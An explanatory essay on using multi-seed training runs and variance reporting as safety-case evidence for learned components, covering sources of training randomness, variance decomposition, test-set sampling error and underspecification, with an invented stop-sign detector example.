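# Multi-seed evaluation and variance reporting as safety evidence for machine-learned components

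## Learned components, random seeds and safety cases

Multi-seed evaluation means training a machine-learned model several times, changing only the random choices, and reporting the spread of results instead of a single score. Researchers adopted it, unevenly, to compare methods more fairly. Engineers who put learned models into cars or aircraft want to use it as safety evidence. They must persuade an assessor that a particular system is acceptably safe, and it is not obvious how much the spread between training runs helps.

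A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is usually a neural network.

### How training works and where chance enters

A neural network computes an answer, such as the position and type of a road sign, from numbers, such as the brightness values of a camera image. It does this through a sequence of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions between them. The entries of the matrices are called weights. A network may have millions of weights, and together they determine what it does.

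Training sets a network's weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a weight update. In the forward pass, the network processes a small batch of labelled examples, and a loss function turns its errors into one number, the loss. The gradient calculation finds, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The update then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, from w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient on that batch and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. These steps repeat with the next batch. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, and a run may take hundreds of epochs before the engineers stop it and freeze the weights.

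The software draws the initial weights at random, often from a bell curve centred on zero, because nobody knows good ones in advance. It also shuffles the data, so the contents and order of the batches are random. Many projects use data augmentation, which randomly alters examples during training, for instance by cropping an image or flipping it left to right, to stretch a limited dataset. Dropout, another common technique, switches off a random subset of the network's internal units at each step so that the output does not depend too heavily on a few of them.

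Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list these sources together with an unintended one, computer arithmetic. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. In a format that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the discrepancy appears only in the last of them. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in its own pattern, and according to *Hawkeye* (2026) its specialised matrix cores also round at different points from an ordinary processor. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) points out that software frameworks add to the variation, for instance by timing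 several algorithms and using whichever ran fastest. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation, and found that training magnifies small differences.

A seed controls most, but not all, of the randomness in a training run. It is the starting number that a generator, a fixed rule, turns into a long sequence that looks random. With the same seed in the same environment, a run repeats its intended random choices, such as the initial weights and the data shuffles. Donaghy and colleagues note that one seed produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple graphics processor. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for a widely used training framework, states that identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms. Exact repetition is possible, but it slows training.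 Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step of the training, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware.

The training procedure is everything that determines a trained model except the random draw: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the settings, the software and the rules for using randomness. A training run executes this procedure once and produces one model. The deployed model is the one trained model, with frozen weights, that goes into the product. Run-to-run variation is the difference in score or behaviour between models produced by the same procedure.

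### Describing a spread of scores

If a team trains n models and gets the scores x₁ to xₙ, the mean is their sum divided by n. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by n − 1. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The 95% describes the method, so it doesn't show whether a particular interval contains the true value. When only one end of the range matters, as is often the case in safety work, engineers use a confidence bound, which is a single limit with the same kind of guarantee.

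The University of Edinburgh's *error bars*, a page of course notes, distinguishes two uncertainties that the error bars in a table of results can represent. One is run-to-run variation, which the standard deviation across repeated trainings describes. The other is test-sampling error, which arises because the test set is finite, so the same frozen model would score slightly differently on another, equally representative set of examples. Test-sampling error shrinks as the test set grows, but training more models does not reduce it for any one of them.

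### What a safety case is made of

In many hazardous industries, the people who build or operate a system must make a safety case to show that it is safe. The first formal safety cases appeared in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, connects their spread to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. Regulators, who had relied mostly on prescriptive codes, then began to ask operators for their own reasoned arguments. The British defence standard, as given in the Ministry of Defence procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

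A safety case therefore has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The top claim might be that a car responds safely to stop signs. The argument divides it into smaller claims about the camera, the sign detector and the brakes, and keeps dividing those until a test report or an analysis can support each one directly. Kelly reviewed real cases and complained that people neglect the argument. They supply hundreds of pages of fault trees and leave the reader to guess how these show that the system is safe. He calls such evidence unexplained, and he calls an argument without evidence unfounded.

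Kelly also separates arguments about the product, which rest on analysis and testing, from arguments about the process that made it, which rest on the tools, methods and care used. He writes that practitioners generally regard process arguments as weaker but still use them widely, and that they can supplement a direct argument about the product.

The main evidence for a learned component has usually been a single number, the trained model's score on a test set of examples not used in training. This is sensible, within limits. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that meet it, but nobody can do this with millions of weights, so reviewers have to rely mostly on testing. Requirements are also often stated as rates, which tests measure directly, and the score describes the one model that goes into the product.

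Habit and cost explain the rest. Machine learning research developed around shared tasks with fixed training and test data, on which each new method had to beat the previous one's score. Repeating the training costs money, and Bouthillier (2021) observed that most researchers can afford only a few model fits, so many sources of variation go unexamined. This does no harm as long as everyone takes the score to describe one trained model, but researchers were taking it to describe the method.

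### From one score to a distribution

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, showed how that reading can be wrong. They compared two then-recent programs for named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Programs are scored by F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names found. Ma and Hovy had published an F1 score of 91.21% for their program, against 90.94% published by Lample and colleagues for theirs, and concluded that their own was a significant improvement. Reimers and Gurevych reran both programs many times, changing only the seed.

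| System | Published F1 | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21% | 86 | 89.99% | 90.64% | 91.00% | 0.24 points |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94% | 41 | 90.19% | 90.81% | 91.14% | 0.18 points |

On the median run the order reversed: the Lample system was ahead by 0.17 points, and its scores varied less. That lead is too small to make much of, and when Reimers and Gurevych held everything else equal, they found no statistically significant difference between the two designs on this task. The published 91.21% is also higher than all 86 reruns, so luck with the seed is probably not the whole explanation, and some difference in software or set-up may have contributed. The spread is a firmer result, since the best and worst reruns of the Ma and Hovy system were a full point apart, nearly four times the gap on which the claim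 of improvement had rested.

Reimers and Gurevych then trained 1,830 network configurations across five language tasks, each twice with different seeds. The median gap between the two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 points across tasks, but in one extreme case the first seed gave 82.5% and the second 74.3%. These were recurrent networks, an older kind, so the sizes of the gaps do not carry over to an image detector. Choosing the best run on a development set, which is data reserved for such decisions, did not solve the problem. The Lample run with the best development score reached 90.31% on the test, while the runner-up reached 91.00%. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but does not solve the problem either, because, as Reimers and Gurevych put it, nothing justifies choosing one seed over another. They proposed comparing whole distributions of scores.

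Machine learning conferences have adopted a milder version of this idea through reproducibility checklists. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how NeurIPS, which it calls the field's largest conference, tried out a checklist on its 2018 papers and required it for submissions in 2019. The checklist asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and for results with both an average and a measure of variation. Language-processing researchers adopted similar items, for example in NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist*. Among the 2019 NeurIPS submissions, 87% reported clearly defining their statistics, but 36% marked error bars as not applicable. Pineau and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the checklist improved the papers.

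The wording has since grown longer. Authors now have to name the factors that their error bars capture and say whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors, though NeurIPS still accepts "no" from those who explain that repetition would cost too much. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers "no" for that reason and presents this as common practice for large language models. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticises the longer form as "statistics creep" but grants that it is worth checking whether a result is stable or wildly variable. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, report that people who repeat their training typically do three to ten runs, which they consider too few to reveal rare bad outcomes.

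### A stop-sign detector

Suppose a carmaker trains a network to find stop signs in video. The network must detect a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres of the car, a requirement that Hawkins (2025) set in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. All the results that follow are invented for illustration.

The team fixes its training procedure and runs it twenty times, each with a different seed. Nineteen of the models average 96.8%. The other scores 91.0%, and no code error or data change explains it. The mean over all twenty is 96.5%. If the team sets its performance bar, the score below which a run counts as failed, at 95%, then one run in twenty has failed. The run failure probability is the chance that a new run would miss the bar, and one failure in twenty runs gives only a rough estimate of it. The team ships one of the nineteen,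 which finds the sign in 3,880 of 4,000 test frames, or 97.0%.

An assessor who received only the mean would learn that the procedure exceeds the threshold by a point and a half, but not that one run fell four points short. One who received only the 97.0% would not know that there had been other runs. It is harder to say whether the second assessor has missed anything important, since the bad model will never drive a car. But that model came from the same data and code as the good one, and models with nearly equal scores can still behave differently on inputs missing from the test, a condition researchers call underspecification.

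"The deployed model detects stop signs in at least 95% of such frames" is a model claim, which concerns one frozen set of weights. "This training procedure reliably yields detectors that meet this threshold" is a process claim, which concerns the models that the procedure tends to produce. The 4,000 frames are mainly evidence about the first claim and the twenty runs mainly about the second, so a safety case that uses both has to keep the two claims separate.

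## Where the variation between training runs comes from

The carmaker's twenty training runs used the same data, code and settings, yet one model scored almost six points below the average of the others. An engineer would look for the random choice responsible, hoping to control it. Researchers have looked for such causes in image classifiers, language models and image generators, and they disagree about which random choice matters most. They disagree partly because they divide the variation among its causes in different ways.

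### What can differ between two runs

Two training runs can differ in their initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout. The initial weights have to be random because units that started with equal weights would receive equal updates and keep computing the same thing.

Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), call these choices algorithmic factors and separate them from implementation-level factors, which come from the software libraries and the hardware. For example, if several processes prepare batches in parallel, the batches may arrive in the order the processes finish, even with a fixed shuffling seed.

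The data can also change, because a team may collect new examples or divide the old ones differently into training and test sets. Researchers imitate this with the bootstrap. They draw a training set at random from the available examples, putting each example back after drawing it, and test on the examples they never drew. Finally, teams must choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training starts. They search for good ones by training models under many combinations and keeping the combination that scores best. Repeating the search usually gives a different combination.

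A training procedure includes its data and settings, so new data or a new search for settings makes a new procedure, and the resulting difference is not run-to-run variation in the strict sense. Whether a safety team should count that difference depends on the claim it is making. If a carmaker trains on one dataset with fixed settings, only the seed and the machine can vary. If it claims that yearly retraining on new footage will always meet the performance bar, it also has to count variation from the data and the search.

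### Dividing a variance

The law of total variance is the basic tool. Let Y be the score of a run and A one source of randomness, say initialization. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)].

E[Y | A] is the average score over all runs that share one initialization, so Var(E[Y | A]) measures how much that average varies between initializations. E[Var(Y | A)] is the variance among runs with the same initialization, averaged over initializations.

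The law is exact, but it does not divide the variance into a separate share for each source. Suppose there are only two initializations and two data orders, all four combinations are equally likely, and the scores are as follows.

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization 1 | 97% | 96% |
| Initialization 2 | 96% | 97% |

The mean is 96.5%, and every score is half a point from it, so the variance is 0.25. Each initialization also averages 96.5%, so Var(E[Y | A]) is zero and initialization accounts for none of the variance under the law of total variance. But a team that varies only the initialization and always uses data order 1 gets 97% and 96%, which have the same variance of 0.25. A team that varies only the data order gets the same result. The share of variance attributed to initialization therefore depends on whether the experiment also varies the data order.

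The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one source depends on the value of the other. For two sources A and B that the software draws independently, the total variance is σ²(A) + σ²(B) + σ²(AB), where σ²(AB) is the variance due to the interaction. Varying A alone, with B fixed, gives on average σ²(A) + σ²(AB), and varying B alone gives σ²(B) + σ²(AB), so their sum counts the interaction twice.

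Researchers can change one source of variation at a time, which is simple and shows how much spread each source can produce by itself. Or they can cross the sources by training models for every combination of values, then fit a statistical model that estimates a separate variance, called a variance component, for each source. Crossing needs more runs because the number of combinations multiplies with each added source.

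### Five tasks and 200 seeds per source

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) changed one source of variation at a time in five tasks: classifying small photographs, marking which pixels of a photograph belong to which object, judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether one text follows from another, and predicting how strongly a protein fragment binds to an immune-system molecule. The two language tasks used BERT, a language model already trained on general text. Every run of these two tasks started from the same BERT weights, so initialization affected only the final layer.

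For each source of variation, the researchers trained 200 models, changing only that source's seed each time. They did another 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise. They varied the data by bootstrap resampling. For hyperparameters, they ran each of three search methods 20 times, with 200 trials per search. The experiments took about eight years of GPU time.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data produced the most variance. Initialization generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order, and repeating the hyperparameter search produced on average about as much as initialization. The total was of the same order as the published improvements on the benchmarks they studied. They warned that the contributions are not independent, so adding them up does not give the total.

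They drew a practical conclusion about averages. Runs that share a fixed choice, such as one set of hyperparameters, have correlated scores. If each run has variance σ² and the average correlation between runs is ρ, the mean of k runs has variance

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρσ².

More runs shrink the σ²/k term but don't remove the term with ρ, the correlation between runs. At ρ = 0.2, twenty runs give a variance of 0.05σ² + 0.19σ² = 0.24σ², about what four independent runs would achieve. Bouthillier and colleagues measured a stronger effect when they compared studies that needed less compute with full repetitions that included a fresh hyperparameter search. A hundred runs that varied only the initialization estimated average performance no better than about two full repetitions, even on the most favourable task. Varying everything except the search matched between two and a hundred full repetitions,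 depending on the task, and took 21 hours instead of 1,070 for the full version. They recommend randomizing as many sources of variation as possible.

To compare two methods, they propose measuring how often one beats the other across such runs, with 75% as the threshold for a meaningful difference. About 29 runs of each method are enough to detect that reliably. They say their analysis is for people who control the training. It does not apply to someone who receives a finished model, because the only source of variation left is the test data. This limit matters for safety work because a frozen model in a car is a finished model.

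### The error that comes from the test set

Each bootstrap draw changes the test examples along with the training examples, and chance variation in the test examples accounts for most of the spread in the bootstrap result. The spread therefore doesn't show that different training data make much better or worse models.

Suppose a frozen model has probability p of being right on any test item, and its errors are independent. Its score on n items then follows the binomial distribution, the one that describes the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and the standard deviation of the score is

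√(p(1 − p)/n).

The smallest language task that Bouthillier and colleagues used had 277 test items, and accuracy on it was about 66%. The formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.66 × 0.34/277) = 0.0285, or 2.85 points. For the film reviews, with 872 items at 95% accuracy, it gives 0.74 points, and for the photographs, with 10,000 items at 91%, it gives 0.29. The standard deviations they measured by bootstrapping were close to these values.

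For the carmaker's shipped model, which scored 97.0% on 4,000 frames, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.27 points. That assumes the frames are independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If the 4,000 frames came from 100 approaches to a sign, and the detector either saw the sign throughout an approach or missed it throughout, the effective n would be 100 and the standard deviation 1.7 points.

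A seed study on one fixed test set does not measure the error that comes from sampling the test set. All twenty models were tested on the same 4,000 frames. If those frames happened to include too few signs in heavy rain, every model's score came out too high by roughly the same amount. This raises the mean of the twenty scores but leaves the differences between them about the same, so the standard deviation across seeds does not reflect the error.

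The finite test set does enter the seed spread in a different way. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. Some test images were borderline, and models from the same procedure got them right in some runs and wrong in others, almost as if each image were a separate coin toss. With 10,000 images these tosses do not quite cancel, so scores differ even between models that are equally good. On average over test sets, the variance between runs is

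(1 − 1/n) × (variance in true accuracy) + (1/n) × (average variance on a single item),

where true accuracy means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan measured a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs on the test set. After removing the coin-toss part, he estimated that true accuracy varied by only 0.033 points. The binomial formula gives 0.23 points for the uncertainty of any one of these models, at 94.4% on 10,000 images. Here a table of seeds would overstate how much the models differ in quality and still understate how uncertain each model's score is.

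This result has exceptions. When Jordan adapted the larger version of BERT to a language task 1,000 times, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, mostly because the models really did differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs but by 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The carmaker's failed run scored almost six points below the others on the same frames, a far larger gap than borderline frames would normally produce.

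### Crossing the sources

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) used the crossed design in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*. They re-examined a published method for summarizing news articles, which fine-tunes a pretrained language model with an added penalty meant to keep the fine-tuning stable. They trained 30 models, one for each combination of three penalty strengths, two kinds of random noise used in the penalty, and five seeds. Each model summarized every test article, and a program scored the summaries by their word overlap with a human reference.

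They use a linear mixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, effects of the article, penalty strength, noise type and seed, and a residual. The model assumes that each effect comes from a normal distribution and estimates the variance of each distribution. On the first of their three scoring scales, articles accounted for 55.8% of the variance, penalty strength for 15.0%, the seed for 0.7%, the noise type for 0.3% and the residual for 27.1%. Across all three scales, the seed accounted for less than 1%, while penalty strength accounted for 8% to 28%.

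The seed's small share of the variance may understate its effect. More than half of the total variance comes from some articles being harder to summarize than others, which makes every other share look small. The statistical model also had no interaction terms, so a seed that did well with a weak penalty and badly with a strong one, like the initializations in the two-by-two table, would add to the residual and not to the seed's share. Five seeds and two noise types are also few values from which to estimate a variance. Still, the seed probably had little effect on average scores in this case, because the unmodified baseline varied by less than 0.2 points over 18 seeds.

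The choice of penalty mattered much more. With the best settings, the new method beat the baseline 44.72 to 44.15 on the first scale. Averaged over all 30 combinations, it lost 41.06 to 44.15. A team that found the best settings and then varied only the seed would have reported a small spread and missed how fragile the advantage was.

### Initialization or data order?

Studies that tried to separate the effects of the intended random choices reached conflicting results. According to Jordan, Fort and colleagues found in 2019 that data order affected predictions less than initialization did, at least with a learning rate below the best one. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar result. They trained a network to classify photographs, five times per condition on an ordinary processor, and measured the share of test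 images on which two runs gave different answers. With nothing fixed, two runs disagreed on 7.96% of images. Fixing the data order and augmentation barely reduced this, to 7.87%, while fixing the initialization reduced it to 5.74%. Fixing both reduced it to exactly zero. Jordan reads Bouthillier and colleagues as finding that data order has the larger effect, although their own text describes the two effects as comparable.

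Some of this conflict is only apparent, because disagreement on single images is a different quantity from the spread of scores. In Bhojanapalli's experiments, the average accuracy stayed near 91.7% whichever source was fixed. Summers and Dinneen offered a deeper explanation, that each source alone produced nearly as much variation as all of them together. They trained an image classifier 100 times per condition, varying one source and fixing the others. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points for initialization, 0.25 for data shuffling, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for the arithmetic of the graphics processor's library, compared with 0.26 when everything varied.

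They then looked for the smallest change that would produce the same spread. They trained one model with every source of randomness fixed, then retrained it after changing one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows. The two models differed by 0.18 points of accuracy after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Both ended near 90% accuracy, but they were different networks. Repeating this 100 times with different weights gave a standard deviation of 0.21 points, nearly as large as that from all the sources of randomness together.

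A slightly different weight gives a slightly different gradient on the next batch, which moves every weight slightly differently, and over thousands of steps the two runs drift apart. Linear models, which have no hidden layers, have a loss with a single lowest value that training reaches from any start, and a one-bit change altered none of their test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. Runs also diverge when the variation begins later in training. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting a source of randomness vary, and the final spread was almost as large as when it varied from the start.

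On this account, any one source of randomness is enough to produce the variation, so the variation can't be attributed to one source in particular. Jordan repeated the experiment and found that this is true only of long training. After four epochs, varying the initialization alone gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything was varied, so the sources still had somewhat separate effects. After 64 epochs the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, a difference that Jordan could not distinguish from zero with 8,000 runs. Studies that use different training lengths and learning rates are therefore likely to rank the sources differently.

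### Hardware and software

If a one-bit change is enough to make training runs differ, rounding differences on a graphics processor should be too. Pham and colleagues tested this by fixing every seed and training a large image classifier 16 times on the same processor with the same libraries. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, the largest gap they found across six networks. In a normal distribution, the best and worst of 16 runs typically lie about three and a half standard deviations apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 points here.

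Accuracy on images of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5% across the same 16 models. These percentages match 8 and 19 correct out of 21, so the class may have had very few test images, in which case a few changed answers would shift its accuracy a lot. Even so, a difference of 11 correct answers out of 21 with every seed fixed is striking, and the overall score barely reflected it.

Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small, old network for reading handwritten digits, sixteen times with all sources of randomness left on. Accuracies ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, and four of the runs stayed below 20%. In their survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware could make identical runs differ. Of 225 recent papers that trained and evaluated deep learning systems, only about a fifth used repeated identical runs.

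Training tools can contribute to variation between runs even when overall accuracy doesn't show it. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that nondeterminism in the tools had no noticeable effect on overall accuracy across several kinds of hardware. Hagmann and colleagues, summarizing this work, add that part of the variation remains even with identical data, settings and infrastructure, and that some random choices in training strongly affect results on particular subsets of the data. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different models of graphics processor and different versions of PyTorch, and had to restrict each task to one type of machine. Even then, they could not make their image segmentation task repeat exactly.

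Summers and Dinneen estimate that making their library deterministic reduces its speed by about 15%. Exact repetition helps with debugging and lets an assessor confirm how a model was produced, but a deterministic run is still only one sample from the possible training outcomes.

Rounding noise does not always cause as much variation as a change in initialization. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed both initialization and data order on a GPU, the weights of two runs began to differ within 100 steps, but the finished models disagreed on 3.7% of images, about half the rate when the initialization varied.

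### Shares that add up to more than the whole

*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) shows the problem with percentages most clearly. It studies networks that learn to turn random noise into pictures. Training these networks adds fresh noise at every step, a source of randomness that the classifiers above lack. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts 50,000 generated pictures and a set of real ones into lists of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two collections are, so a lower score is better.

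One study trained 25 image-generating networks with different seeds and generated ten sets of pictures from each. The average FID was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.438 between networks and 0.137 between sets from the same network. Researchers who report error bars for such models usually generate new sets from a single network, so their error bars reflect only the smaller variation. The spread between networks stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average score even with larger networks and longer training.

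Dufour and colleagues then changed one source of training variation at a time. Comparing the sources fairly requires squaring the standard deviations first, because only variances add.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Variance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 0.192 | 100% |
| Training noise only | 0.336 | 0.113 | 59% |
| Initialization only | 0.294 | 0.086 | 45% |
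| Data order only | 0.221 | 0.049 | 25% |
| Sum of the three single sources | | 0.248 | 129% |
| Nothing intended (same-seed control) | 0.047 | 0.002 | 1% |

The separate shares add up to about 129% of the total variance. Dufour and colleagues attribute the excess to overlap between the sources. An interaction between sources would produce such an excess, because each single-source experiment counts it again. But with only 25 runs, the estimate of the total variance is uncertain by about 29%, so the excess could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results of Summers and Dinneen, who had 100 runs per condition. The variances of their four single sources sum to about 320% of the variance with everything varied.

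So a statement such as "initialization causes 45% of the variation" is ambiguous. The figure measures how much variance initialization produces when everything else is held fixed. Fixing the initialization and letting the rest vary may remove a different amount, and in Summers and Dinneen's classifiers it removes almost none. The percentage also depends on the measure of spread. In the FID study, data order accounts for 51% of the total by standard deviation but 25% by variance.

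A single number also doesn't show the shape of the spread. When only data order varied, most networks in the FID study scored almost the same, and a few scored clearly worse. That looks more like the carmaker's nineteen good runs and one bad run than a bell curve. Data order produced the smallest standard deviation of the three sources varied alone, but a safety engineer would care most about those few bad runs.

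Unlike the one-bit experiment, the same-seed control suggests that tiny changes can have little effect on the final score. Dufour and colleagues trained 24 networks with every intended choice fixed, so that only the arithmetic of several graphics processors working together could differ. The weights typically ended about 5% to 6% apart, yet FID varied by just 0.047, less than it varied between sets of pictures from one network. Averaging over 50,000 pictures cannot fully explain this, because FID did pick up a change of initialization. Tiny changes grow to full size in some kinds of training but not in others, and nobody can yet predict which will happen in a new project.

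There is less evidence from language models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute*) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion weights with many passes over a deliberately small text collection. They then averaged the outputs of several models, which improves predictions only to the extent that the models differ. Varying either the data order or the initialization alone gave most of the benefit of varying both, which is consistent with the classifier results. They also estimated the best loss that ever larger models could reach at about 3.43, and this estimate moved by at most 0.02 across three seeds. That is reassuring about their conclusions, but three seeds are too few to reveal much about rare failures, and the 0.02 measures variation in an extrapolated limit, not in the scores of individual runs.

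This gives the carmaker little reason to look for the one random choice responsible. Fixing the initialization seed would probably leave the same spread, produced by the other sources, and fixing everything would reproduce one model exactly without showing what else the procedure could produce. The team would do better to let every intended source vary in each run, using the hardware and software versions planned for the final training and recording them. It should also decide beforehand whether its claim covers new data and new hyperparameter searches, because a study that holds these fixed cannot measure the variation they add.

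## Runs with equal scores that behave differently

Once the carmaker has trained its twenty models, it has to decide what to measure on them. Runs can differ in their overall score, their score on a subgroup or condition, such as frames taken in heavy rain, and their answer to a single input, such as one particular frame. Subgroup scores and individual answers can change a lot between runs while the overall score stays the same.

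Suppose two of the nineteen good models, A and B, each find the sign in 3,880 of the 4,000 test frames, and 400 of those frames show heavy rain.

| | Clear weather (3,600 frames) | Heavy rain (400 frames) | All 4,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A finds the sign | 3,528 (98%) | 352 (88%) | 3,880 (97%) |
| Model B finds the sign | 3,492 (97%) | 388 (97%) | 3,880 (97%) |
| Only one of the two finds it | 80 | 40 | 120 |

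Both models score 97%, above the 95% threshold. In rain, however, A misses 48 signs and B misses 12, and on 120 frames one model finds a sign that the other misses. With the same scores, the number of such frames could be anywhere from 0 to 240.

### What the data leave open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both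 give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second. Which pair the fitting program returns depends on the value of D it starts from.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much such freedom matters for individual answers. A prediction problem shows predictive multiplicity if models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions. Let h₀ be the baseline model, R(h) the error rate of a model h on n training examples, and ε a tolerance, such as one percentage point. The competing models are all those in the chosen class that are at most ε worse than the baseline:

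S = {h : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε}.

Ambiguity is the share of examples whose prediction at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single competing model would change:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum, but they can give very different results. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points in four groups of 25, where each of the four best linear classifiers gets a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, and any two of them differ on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100% because every point's predicted label changes under some choice of model.

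With two possible answers, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed 2R(h₀) + ε. A more accurate baseline therefore lowers this limit. For detectors with a 3% error rate and ε = 0, the limit is 6%, which corresponds to the 240 frames above.

The real problems that Marx and colleagues studied left much more room for models to disagree, because the models were wrong about a third of the time. On one dataset for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, an exact search found a linear model that scored within one point of the best but disagreed with it on 17% of predictions, and 44% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one competing model. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models by ordinary means with different settings, these figures were only 7% and 10%. They warn that such a sample can detect conflicting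 predictions but cannot rule them out.

That warning also applies to seed studies. Retraining an ordinary linear model with new seeds returns nearly the same model each time, even when the data allow many competing models. A small spread between runs may therefore mean only that the procedure always picks the same one. The exact search, however, can find models that no realistic training run would produce, so ambiguity overstates the variation a carmaker would see by retraining. Evidence for a process claim should come from the models that training tends to return, which repeated runs sample directly.

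### Ties on the ordinary test, gaps on harder ones

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether neural networks are underspecified in practice by training replicate models, checking that they tied on the ordinary test, and then running stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers, changing only the seed. They also took a larger model, BiT, already trained on a huge photograph collection, and fine-tuned it 30 times with different seeds and three ways of initialising the new weights. The stress tests used the ordinary ImageNet test photographs with strong artificial corruptions, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

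| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

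The spread in accuracy between the fifty ResNet-50 runs was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. This matters less than the BiT result on low-contrast images, because the ResNet-50 runs were only 20% accurate on pixelated images and an engineer would reject them all. The BiT models were partly competent on low contrast, and the seed still moved their accuracy by about two points either way. Changing the brightness barely widened the spread.

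The correlation between a run's ordinary score and its accuracy on the corrupted images was indistinguishable from zero. The only moderate correlation was for BiT on ObjectNet. Success on one kind of corruption also did not predict success on another.

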